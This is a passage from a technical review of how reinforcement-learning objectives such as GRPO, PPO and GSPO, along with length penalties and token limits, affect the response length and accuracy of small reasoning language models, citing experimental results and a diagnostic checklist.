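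*R²PO* (2026) reports a much smaller change on 100 grade-school problems. From an early to a later version of a GRPO model, correct responses stayed at 212 tokens while incorrect ones grew from 281 to 295. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, incorrect responses were also much longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging.

Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the way GRPO spreads the advantage over a response's tokens. Their plot also fits another explanation. The number of incorrect responses fell throughout training, so the errors that remained probably came from harder questions, which tend to get longer responses. The average length of incorrect responses could then rise even if the model wrote no more on any given question.

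They also trained a version on correct responses only. Its correct and incorrect responses stayed about equally long, so the growth in the GRPO run depended on learning from errors. But this version solved 53.6% of the Countdown problems, compared with 71.4% for GRPO. Leaving out incorrect responses removes everything a model learns from its mistakes, as well as any length bias, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division. For a model a third of the size, the correct-only version did better than GRPO, solving 44.0% against 37.7%.

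### Growth without a single success

Fatemi and colleagues also attribute the growth in length to PPO, but through a somewhat different mechanism. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the text so far. A token's advantage depends on how the prediction changes after that token and on the difference between the final reward and the last prediction. A discount parameter, $\lambda$, controls how much this difference affects earlier tokens. A token $l$ places before the end receives $\lambda^l$ of it, so at the common setting of 0.95 the effect halves about every 14 tokens.

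If $R$ is the final surprise, the influences on all the tokens add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, however long the response is. The code then averages over the $T$ tokens of the response. For $\lambda$ below 1, the average loss, which training tries to reduce, is roughly

$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus an error term that stays bounded as the response grows. Take a wrong answer with $R = -0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0025 at 4,000, so a longer failure has a lower loss. For a right answer the sign flips, and a shorter success has the lower loss. At $\lambda = 1$ the main term no longer depends on length, but errors in the value network's predictions can then add up over a long response.

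To test whether the training objective favours length, researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four Olympiad problems that it never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every response earned a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer during training.

The run shows that responses can grow longer even when none of them succeeds. It doesn't establish Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that they grew because training sought a lower loss. With a constant reward, the formula gives a lower loss whenever length rises, whatever the reason for the rise. An update also can't reduce the loss by adjusting $T$, because the responses it uses are already complete. It can only change the probabilities of their tokens.

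Those probabilities suggest a more direct explanation. The penalty falls mainly on the last few dozen tokens, including the marker that ends the response, and it is weaker for long responses. Training therefore discourages stopping early more than stopping late.

GRPO behaved very differently on four unsolvable problems, where responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Because no response succeeded, every advantage was zero and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained. Under GRPO, at least one response to a question has to succeed before the failed ones can make responses longer.

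Fatemi and colleagues also criticize the reasoning behind Dr. GRPO. They point out that a longer response has a larger divisor but also adds more terms to the sum, so the average doesn't automatically shrink. That is true of a response's total contribution, but the argument for Dr. GRPO concerns the push on each token, which does shrink. They argue instead that when the advantage is negative, GRPO lowers the probability of the end marker and so encourages the model to continue. But GRPO also lowers the probability of every other token in a wrong response, so their argument doesn't show whether responses will get longer or shorter overall.

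A standard result about this kind of training supports the case against dividing by length. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the average update, provided that each token receives the full amount, so a constant penalty for failure should have no average effect on length. Dividing by length breaks this rule. If a model is equally likely to fail in 200 tokens or in 800, a penalty of 0.5 becomes 0.0025 per token for the short failure and 0.000625 for the long one, so short failures become less common relative to long ones.

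Fatemi and colleagues trained the model on three sets of four AIME problems that it could sometimes solve, with average success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%. With both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and responses got shorter instead of longer on all three sets.

They suggest that in ordinary training, repeated failure first makes a model write more, and some of the longer attempts then happen to succeed and earn a reward. If so, the extra tokens could be useful even though the model didn't start writing them because they helped. Even if a biased objective explains why responses got longer, that doesn't show the added reasoning is useless.

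### Eight problems that shorten the reasoning

The same analysis suggests that further training after the main phase, on problems the model sometimes solves, can shorten its responses. Fatemi and colleagues gave two R1-Distill models a second phase of PPO on just eight competition problems. A correct answer earned +1, an incorrect one −0.5, and a response without a properly boxed answer −1. The table gives accuracy and average length before and after this second phase.

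| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |
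| 7B, AMC 2023 | 89.4% | 88.1% | 5,674 | 3,220 |
| 7B, MMLU-STEM | 50.7% | 58.1% | 1,093 | 701 |

Average length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points on every mathematics benchmark. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a large gain on MMLU-STEM, and the team describes accuracy as preserved or improved. The MMLU-STEM gain may partly reflect better formatting, since the second phase penalized answers without a box.

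Most of the deleted text was evidently unnecessary, but the small, consistent drops in mathematics accuracy suggest that some of it was needed. The team also chose which saved version of each model to report, based on short responses and reasonable accuracy, so another choice would have given a different balance between length and accuracy.

The second phase helped most when the model always picked its most likely next token, a setting in which small reasoning models often get stuck repeating themselves. In that setting, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 70% to 81%. Some of the text that the second phase removed may therefore have been repetition.

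### Whether the two pulls cancel

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which favours shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that this bias has little effect on training because the contributions of correct and incorrect responses to a GRPO update are generally balanced.

In the example with two correct and two incorrect responses, the pulls cancel. A habit shared by the two short responses, such as stopping at the first result, gets a pull of +0.005 from one and −0.005 from the other. The total advantages of correct and incorrect responses also balance at other success rates. With 4 correct responses out of 16, the correct ones have a combined advantage of 4 × 1.73, or about 6.9, and the incorrect ones have 12 × −0.58, or about −6.9. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues,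 2026) and *EviRover* (2026) both derive this balance.

However, equal totals make the pulls on length cancel only if correct and incorrect responses also have similar lengths, and incorrect ones are usually longer. Suppose a group contains two correct responses of 200 tokens, an incorrect one of 400 and an incorrect one of 1,600, and that a single early token decides which kind the model writes. The push on that token is −0.0025 for the shorter error and −0.000625 for the longer one. Both errors become less common, but the shorter kind declines faster, so the remaining errors are longer on average. Without the division by length, both would decline at the same rate.

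The average length of all responses can still fall in this example, because short correct answers are replacing errors. In *NGRPO* (2025), test responses became steadily shorter during training with GRPO, PPO and a related method called DAPO. A length bias in the formula therefore does not guarantee that responses will grow.

Instead of dividing by each response's length, DAPO and several other methods divide by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in the four-response example then gets a push of size 0.0005. But a long response now has more total influence, so when errors are longer, they outweigh the successes. Huang and colleagues and *EviRover* treat this as a separate bias, though whether it is one depends on the standard used. Dr. GRPO is derived from the goal of maximizing expected reward, which requires equal weight on every token but not equal total influence for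 successes and errors.

The choice made little difference to accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments with two models and two training sets. The peak accuracy of the two methods differed by at most 1.3 points, and neither was consistently better.

The division can also make a model slower to learn useful long reasoning, because the model learns less from each token of a long successful response. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives this as its reason for weighting all tokens equally. It trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning modes, and the long mode handles the hardest problems.

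### A method that makes responses shorter

The length bias has a stronger effect, in the opposite direction, in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). This method compares the probability of a whole response before and after an update, instead of treating each token separately. Its ratio is

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)}\right)^{1/\ell_i}$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the response's probability under the current weights and $\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)$ its probability when the model sampled it. The exponent brings the division by length back into the update. GSPO also clips whole responses at once, which removes far more tokens from an update than GRPO's clipping does.

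Developers often make the upper limit on the ratio looser than the lower limit. Liu, Yin and colleagues explain that this clips more incorrect responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and the division favors the shorter ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that works with images and text, with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss function. Responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, but average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by similar amounts, from 39.2% to 44.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with GSPO. In this setting, most of the gain evidently didn't depend on longer responses. The tasks were visual problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, so the same may not hold for long competition proofs.

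Their own method multiplies each response's contribution by its length to undo the division. Compared with GSPO, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average response length from 2,611 tokens to 3,940 and its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 41.3%. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, length rose from 6,757 tokens to 11,014 and average AIME accuracy from 68.0% to 80.0%. Removing a length bias can therefore make responses longer as well as shorter. The gains fit the idea that GSPO suppressed useful reasoning, but the new method also lets the model learn more from each long response, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the added length.

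GSPO doesn't always shorten responses. The image model's responses shrank when it trained on one set of problems but grew when Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set that required more complex reasoning. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), responses grew slowly but continuously under GSPO, while response length and accuracy leveled off together under GRPO.

*VESPO* (2026) points out that GSPO's exponent can also give the same ratio to responses whose overall probabilities have changed by different amounts. If every token has become 0.1% more likely, a 200-token response as a whole has become 1.22 times as likely and an 800-token response 2.22 times, but GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.001.

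### Checking a training run

The usual plot of average response length can hide a large increase in the length of incorrect responses. Suppose correct responses average 1,000 tokens and incorrect ones 3,000, and accuracy rises from 40% to 70%. If neither length changes, the overall average falls from 2,200 tokens to 1,600 because fewer responses are incorrect. If incorrect responses grow to an average of 5,000 tokens, the overall average stays at 2,200.

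A developer can look for a length bias as follows:

1. Find what the loss code divides each token's contribution by: the response's own length, the group's total tokens or a constant. The algorithm's name isn't enough, as the PPO implementations show. For PPO, note $\lambda$ too, and for GSPO, count how many correct and incorrect responses the clipping removes.
2. Save versions of the model throughout training, and have each one answer the same held-out questions several times, with a token limit that few responses reach.
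3. Plot the average lengths of correct and incorrect responses separately, alongside accuracy.
4. Repeat the plot using only questions that every saved version sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and give each question equal weight. Errors can't then appear to grow just because the remaining ones come from harder questions.
5. Mark where the reward levels off, and check whether length keeps growing after that point.
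6. If it does, resume training from that point twice on the same data, once with the original divisor and once with a constant.

The objective is the most likely cause if incorrect responses to the same questions keep getting longer after the reward has leveled off, while correct ones don't. If the constant divisor then stops this growth without lowering accuracy, dividing by response length caused the later growth, and the extra length wasn't needed for accuracy. If responses keep getting longer in both resumed runs, dividing by response length isn't the main cause.

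If correct responses are getting longer, the division is a less likely cause, since it favors shorter responses among the correct ones. It could still be the cause, because a model can pick up a habit of writing at length from its failures and carry it over to questions it gets right. A flat training reward can also mislead, as it may mean only that the model has solved nearly all the training problems it can. If held-out accuracy is still rising, the continued growth in length may be useful.

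## Training comparable models to different lengths

The most direct way to test whether length growth is worth having is to train the same starting model several times and change only how strongly each run rewards or penalizes length. The resulting models might average 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens, and the developer compares their accuracy. Every run uses the same problems and the same number of updates, so the amount of training can't explain the differences in accuracy. It could on the DeepSeek-R1-Zero curve, where the versions with longer traces had also trained for longer.

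Training comparable models to different lengths also avoids the main objection to forcing a model to keep reasoning or cutting its reasoning short, which is that the model has to work at a length it wasn't trained for. Here each model learns to work at its own length, so a model trained to be brief can learn to plan a brief solution. Hassid and colleagues used a similar design when they fine-tuned models on short reasoning traces, but those models learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

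### Accuracy that peaks at an intermediate length

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota ran this test on three small models: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained all three on mathematics, and also trained the R1-Distill model separately on programming. The training method was based on DAPO, with 16 responses to each question and a limit of about 16,000 tokens per response. At the start, fewer than 10% of responses exceeded that limit. For each model and subject, every run had the same number of updates, between 180 and 480.

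To vary the length, the team applied three penalties at several strengths. One of them, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), gives a response the reward

$$R = c - \beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(p, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, $\ell$ is the response's length, $p$ is the share of the $G$ responses to that question that are correct, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.00001 and a response is 8,000 tokens long. If the model solved the question in 15 of 16 attempts, the penalty is 0.075. If it solved the question only once, the penalty is 0.005. The pressure therefore falls mainly on easy questions, where long reasoning is least likely to be necessary. The other two penalties, RLOO-LP and DRPO, favor shorter responses only among the correct ones.

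For the R1-Distill model, accuracy on all four mathematics benchmarks was highest at an intermediate length, then leveled off or fell, whichever penalty the team used. Accuracy on the programming benchmarks also peaked and then declined. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best penalized version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

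Nohara and colleagues compared the R1-Distill runs after equal computing time and found that the strongly penalized runs still did worse, although they had completed more updates than the others. This is evidence against the explanation that a strong penalty lowers accuracy because shorter responses give the model less text to learn from. For the runs with the longest responses, doubling the evaluation limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't remove the decline in accuracy, because most responses that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one. Some of these may have been endless loops, in which case part of the decline comes from a minority of runaway responses and not from longer reasoning in general.

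On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose with length over the whole range for both Qwen3 models instead of peaking partway. It went from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. Qwen3-1.7B with no penalty also did as well as the best penalized version or slightly better, so the main benefit of a penalty for that model was shorter output.

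With a length penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on AIME 2024 but lower on AIME 2025. Each edition of the competition has 30 problems, so the 5.2-point difference on AIME 2024 is about one and a half problems. If a developer had tested on only one edition, their decision to use the penalty would have depended on which one they chose.

### Better majorities, less reliable single answers

Nohara and colleagues also asked what happens to a model's answers as its responses get longer. So far, accuracy has mostly meant sample accuracy, the share of individual responses that are correct. Mode accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. Mode leakage measures how often a model departs from its own most frequent answer. If $p_q$ is the share of responses to question $q$ that give the most frequent answer, and there are $|Q|$ questions,

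$$\text{mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\,(1 - p_q)$$

Sample accuracy can fall while mode accuracy rises. In this invented example, two versions of a model each answer three questions ten times.

| | Shorter version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 9 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers |
| Question 2 | 9 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers |
| Question 3 | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 5 right, 5 different wrong answers |
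| Sample accuracy | 22 of 30 (73%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Mode accuracy | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mode leakage | 20% | 37% |

The longer version's most frequent answer is right on every question, including the one where the shorter version's most frequent answer is wrong. But the longer version gives other answers more often, so a single response is less likely to be right.

The trained models behaved much like this. Mode accuracy rose more steadily with length than sample accuracy did, and it kept rising where sample accuracy leveled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, mode leakage rose with length throughout. In several other cases, it was high for the shortest-writing models, lowest near the best sample accuracy, and high again for the longest-writing models. The shortest-writing models had no consistent answer. The longest-writing models' most common answer was usually correct, but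 they often gave other answers. In Ghosal and colleagues' statistical model, extra thinking only spreads answers around a fixed center, but in the trained models the center also moved toward the right answer.

Runaway responses could account for some of the leakage, since a response with no answer can't match the most frequent answer. Calculating leakage only for finished responses would show how much of it comes from disagreement between answers.

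Someone who asks once should prefer the shorter version, while someone who asks many times and takes the most common answer may prefer the longer one. But mode accuracy compares the versions at equal numbers of responses, not equal numbers of tokens. Sixteen responses of 12,000 tokens use about as many tokens as 29 responses of 6,600, so the same token budget gives the longer version about half as many responses.

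### Easier steps, more chances to slip

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain the peak differently. In their model, dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier but gives the solver more chances to go wrong. Let $T$ be the difficulty of the problem, $M$ the ability of the model and $N$ the number of steps. In the simplest version, the chance of getting a step's answer wrong is $T/(NM)$, which shrinks as the steps get smaller. There is also a chance $\sigma$ of setting up the wrong step, which doesn't shrink. If every step has to be right, accuracy is

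$$A(N) = \left[(1-\sigma)\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

Suppose that $T/M$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.01:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.5% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 54.2% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The best number of steps is 4. It rises to 8 if the problem is twice as hard and $\sigma$ stays the same, and falls to 2 if the model is twice as capable. Wu and colleagues report both shifts in controlled experiments.

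Other work supports the same two shifts. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems of increasing difficulty, from grade-school questions to the hardest level of MATH, and the reasoning length it settled on rose steadily. More capable models settled on shorter reasoning. However, the length a model settles on is not necessarily the most accurate one, especially if the training objective favors some lengths over others. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) presents a separate theory that also predicts that the best length falls as capability rises. The paper adds that AIME problems vary in difficulty, so no single length is best for the whole set.

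If the best reasoning length falls as a model's ability rises, a model that improves during training should eventually need fewer steps for the same problems. Wu and colleagues report that models do tend toward shorter reasoning as reinforcement learning makes them more accurate. In their 2026 version, they describe the effect as calibration, which could mean lengthening as well as shortening. On this account, the growth of R1-Zero's traces would have been useful if the model started well below its best length, but further growth after it had mastered its problems would be suspect.

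The two accounts of the peak differ most clearly about majority voting. In the step model, lengthening the reasoning on equally hard questions past the point where sample accuracy is highest makes the right answer rarer on every question, so voting should stop improving unless the wrong answers scatter quickly enough to offset this. On Nohara and colleagues' account, voting keeps improving past that point because the most frequent answer is still getting better.

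This difference is harder to see on benchmarks because they mix easy and hard questions. In the ten-response example, the longer version gave fewer right answers on the two easy questions and one more on the hard question. The step model also predicts this if the longer version has passed the best length for easy questions but not for hard ones. Plotting each question's share of right answers against length could distinguish the two accounts, which benchmark averages can't do.

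Only the step model predicts where accuracy should peak. Its prediction that harder questions need more steps fits the AIME 2025 results, where accuracy was still rising at the greatest length. Nohara and colleagues suggest that on such hard problems, their models with the longest responses hadn't reached the length at which scatter outweighs the gains.

Guo and colleagues dispute another part of the step model. In its simplest version, the chance of an error at a step doesn't depend on how late in the trace the step comes. They argue from their swapping puzzles that errors become more likely later on, in which case dividing the work into smaller steps would help less. When they fine-tuned a model on solutions of the best possible length, it gained only 0.9 points. This suggests that a poor choice of length wasn't the main problem on those puzzles, though Wu and colleagues made no numerical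 prediction about such training.

### Shorter responses without a loss

If ordinary training takes a model past its best length, a well-designed penalty should save tokens without lowering accuracy. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tested this with a method called Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³). It multiplies each response's reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

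$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the response and $\bar{\ell}$ the average length in its group. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.75, and one twice as long gets 0.60. An incorrect response gets zero at any length, so the model can't raise its reward by giving short wrong answers. To set $\alpha$, the team looked for the largest value at which a correct response of average length would almost never have a negative advantage.

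They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GR³ and with ordinary GRPO. Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 | 57.1%, 11,079 | 60.1%, 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 46.9%, 8,582 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8%, 6,385 | 90.3%, 7,256 | 93.0%, 3,090 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1%, 3,994 | 92.1%, 5,006 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

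GR³ was more accurate than GRPO on all four benchmarks and used 28% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and 65% fewer on MATH-500. On MATH-500, GRPO added about 1,000 tokens to the average response, but accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On two programming benchmarks, GR³ scored within a point of GRPO with 32% and 56% fewer tokens.

The gains in accuracy may not come from giving shorter responses. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter traces concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter, whereas GRPO spreads it over text that contributes little. If so, the gains come at least partly from GR³ training the model more effectively. The results still show that the model didn't need GRPO's extra tokens to reach GRPO's accuracy.

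When Su and colleagues trained models to prefer shorter responses, most of the reduction in length came from incorrect responses, which were much longer to begin with. Much of the text that such training removes may therefore come from failed attempts.

### Penalties that lower accuracy

Other length penalties have greatly reduced accuracy. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO and subtracted 0.005 from the reward for every token, whether or not the answer was right. After 50 updates, the average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy also fell by between 7 and 14 points on three other sets of arithmetic problems.

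The reward formula explains this result. The average reward on GSM8K would have risen from about 0.15 at the start (0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4) to about 0.21 after 50 updates (0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4), even though accuracy fell, because the formula values a saving of 20 tokens as much as 10 points of accuracy. The model's answers also had little padding to cut, since they averaged only 78 tokens at the start. Xie and colleagues report no matching run without the length penalty, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain, but it almost certainly lowered accuracy.

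A penalty can also do little harm on easy problems and a lot on hard ones. Li and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens. On MATH-500, the model scored 86.5% with 1,438 tokens, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens for ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2024, it scored 32.5%, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO. As the step model predicts, the limit removed mostly unnecessary reasoning on MATH-500 but useful reasoning on AIME 2024.

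### Rewarding length

In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues instead encouraged longer responses by penalizing incorrect ones that were too short. For each question, they set a target somewhat above the length of the starting model's response. An incorrect response loses reward in proportion to how far it falls short of the target, so a response 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1. Length does not affect the reward for a correct response. They also penalized responses in which the same ten-token sequence kept recurring, to discourage the model from reaching the target by repeating itself.

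They added these terms to GSPO and trained Qwen3-4B-Base. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 53.8%, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.5% to 26.7%. A second stage of training with a higher token limit raised the average to 56.3%. Two other models had smaller gains of 2 and 3 points. With plain GRPO the average also improved, from 43.6% to 46.9%, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 18.7% to 16.4%.

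Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to wider exploration within a single response. They measure exploration by counting the distinct ten-token sequences in a trace, and this count rose quickly along with length. The count is only a rough measure, because a trace can repeat the same idea in different words. When they rewarded length without penalizing repetition, accuracy still improved, but the traces became more repetitive.

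The length reward also changes which questions the model learns from. Ordinarily, the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. With the length reward, longer wrong responses score higher than shorter ones, so these questions start to affect training. Some of the improvement could come from that.

Nohara and colleagues raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by shortening responses, while Wang's team raised it by lengthening them, even though both trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. Both may have been moving toward a similar best length, Nohara and colleagues from longer responses and Wang's team from shorter ones. Nohara's unpenalized model wrote more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024, whereas Wang's team limited training responses to 8,192 tokens and started from GSPO, under which responses had grown only slowly.

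### A token limit that becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning nearly always has a limit on response length, because long responses take a lot of compute to generate. This limit can act as an unintended length penalty, since a response that reaches it without an answer gets no reward. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues studied the effect of setting the limit below the length a model would normally use. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, all of which could already reason at length, with limits between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. They tested each model with limits up to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

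Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Its AIME score rose 34.8 points when the test had the same limit, but when the test allowed 64,000 tokens, it scored 30.2 points below the model it started from. It averaged about 5,000 tokens with the 64,000-token limit, down from 27,300 before training. The researchers call this budget internalization and found it in all 18 of their main runs, which covered three models, two limits for each and three random seeds.

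The gain within the limit came partly from learning to finish in time. At 4,000 tokens, the starting model was still reasoning on every AIME problem, so it scored almost nothing. Making it answer at that point added only 8.9 points, so the training must also have taught the model to reason more economically. The trained model couldn't easily recover the accuracy it had lost. When the team removed its answer and added "Wait" up to four times, its accuracy on AIME didn't improve with the 64,000-token limit. The model no longer used its earlier ability, but this doesn't prove that the ability was gone, because adding "Wait" is a weak way to get useful reasoning from a model.

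The team then trained Qwen3.5-4B in several ways, running each variant once. The reinforcement learning runs in the table had a limit of 8,000 tokens. For the last two rows, the team trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions. The columns give AIME accuracy, in percent, at different test limits.

| Training | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
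| GRPO on competition problems | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| The same, with an answer forced at the limit | 7.0 | 31.6 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| The same, held close to the starting model | 32.4 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| GRPO on grade-school problems | 20.7 | 52.7 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Imitation of naturally short solutions | 7.8 | 30.3 | 63.5 | 83.0 |
| Imitation of solutions cut at 4,000 tokens | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 40.4 |

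Much of the harm came from punishing unfinished reasoning. When the model could still give an answer at the limit during training, it kept nearly all its accuracy at 64,000 tokens, but its accuracy at 8,000 didn't improve. Training on grade-school problems, where the reasoning rarely reached the limit, did less harm. Switching to Dr. GRPO's constant divisor made almost no difference, so GRPO's length bias wasn't the cause.

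Both imitation runs trained on solutions of at most about 4,000 tokens. Training on solutions that the team had cut short lowered accuracy at 64,000 tokens to 40.4%, while training on solutions that ended naturally raised it to 83.0%. Short examples therefore aren't harmful in themselves. But naturally short solutions probably come from easier problems, and the model trained on them scored only 7.8% at 8,000 tokens, so it evidently hadn't learned to solve AIME problems briefly.

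For these models, much of the long reasoning on AIME was useful, since accuracy fell by 20 or 30 points when training removed it. On other tasks, most of it was unnecessary. With the 8,000-token training limit, Qwen3.5-4B's responses on GPQA-Diamond shrank from 11,150 tokens to 4,560, while accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell by 2.2 points. On LiveCodeBench, they shrank from 38,320 to 8,310, and accuracy fell by 1.0 point. Training on mathematics shortened the model's reasoning across tasks, whether or not they needed long reasoning.

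The results also suggest that if many responses reach the length limit during training, raising it may let length and accuracy rise together, as they did when DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit. A plateau in length may reflect the limit rather than the point where more reasoning stops helping. Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and length at several test limits, because testing at the training limit alone would have shown only the gain.

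### What differs between the runs besides length

The models in these experiments have between about 1 and 7 billion parameters. If the best length is shorter for more capable models, as Wu and colleagues argue, the peak at 6,600 tokens for Qwen3-4B-Base does not indicate where a much larger model would peak. Larger models may also give their most frequent answer more consistently, which would make accuracy decline more slowly as length increases.

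Most comparisons also use a single run per setting, which matters because reinforcement learning is unstable. One of Nohara and colleagues' ALP runs failed partway through, and they reported a second attempt with the same settings. In a preliminary experiment without a length penalty, they found that making many updates from each batch of responses caused length and accuracy to fall together. With one run per setting, a reader could easily mistake this kind of failure for an effect of shorter reasoning. Benchmark scores are also uncertain. In *Budget Internalization*, the 95% confidence intervals for AIME accuracy are typically about 10 points either way, even with 60 problems and 16 responses to each. Comparing models on the same problems reduces this uncertainty, but differences of 2 or 3 points are still weak evidence.

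No one can directly set the length of a model's responses. A length penalty changes the rewards, which can affect more than length. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct. With ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from them, but a length penalty gives the shorter ones a positive advantage and the longer ones a negative one, unless the code discards such groups. The penalized model then spends part of its training on questions from which the other model learns nothing. Training for shorter responses can also make them longer. This happened when Nohara and colleagues used GFPO, which trains the model only on the shortest 8 of 16 responses. They suspect that discarding long incorrect responses removed the training signal that would have discouraged them.

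One remedy is to train models to the same length by several methods. If different penalties produce models with similar lengths and similar accuracy, the accuracy is more likely due to length than to a quirk of one penalty. Nohara and colleagues did this for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where three penalties gave curves of similar shape, and this is the best evidence that the peak is real for that model. Li and colleagues' results with the same starting model show how much the training method can matter. On MATH-500, the version with the fixed 4,000-token limit averaged 1,438 tokens and scored 86.5%, while one trained with a penalty relative to the group's average length averaged 1,349 tokens and scored 76.0%. A difference of about 90 tokens is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 10 points, so a developer who finds that one penalty lowers accuracy should try another before concluding that the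 model needed the longer reasoning.
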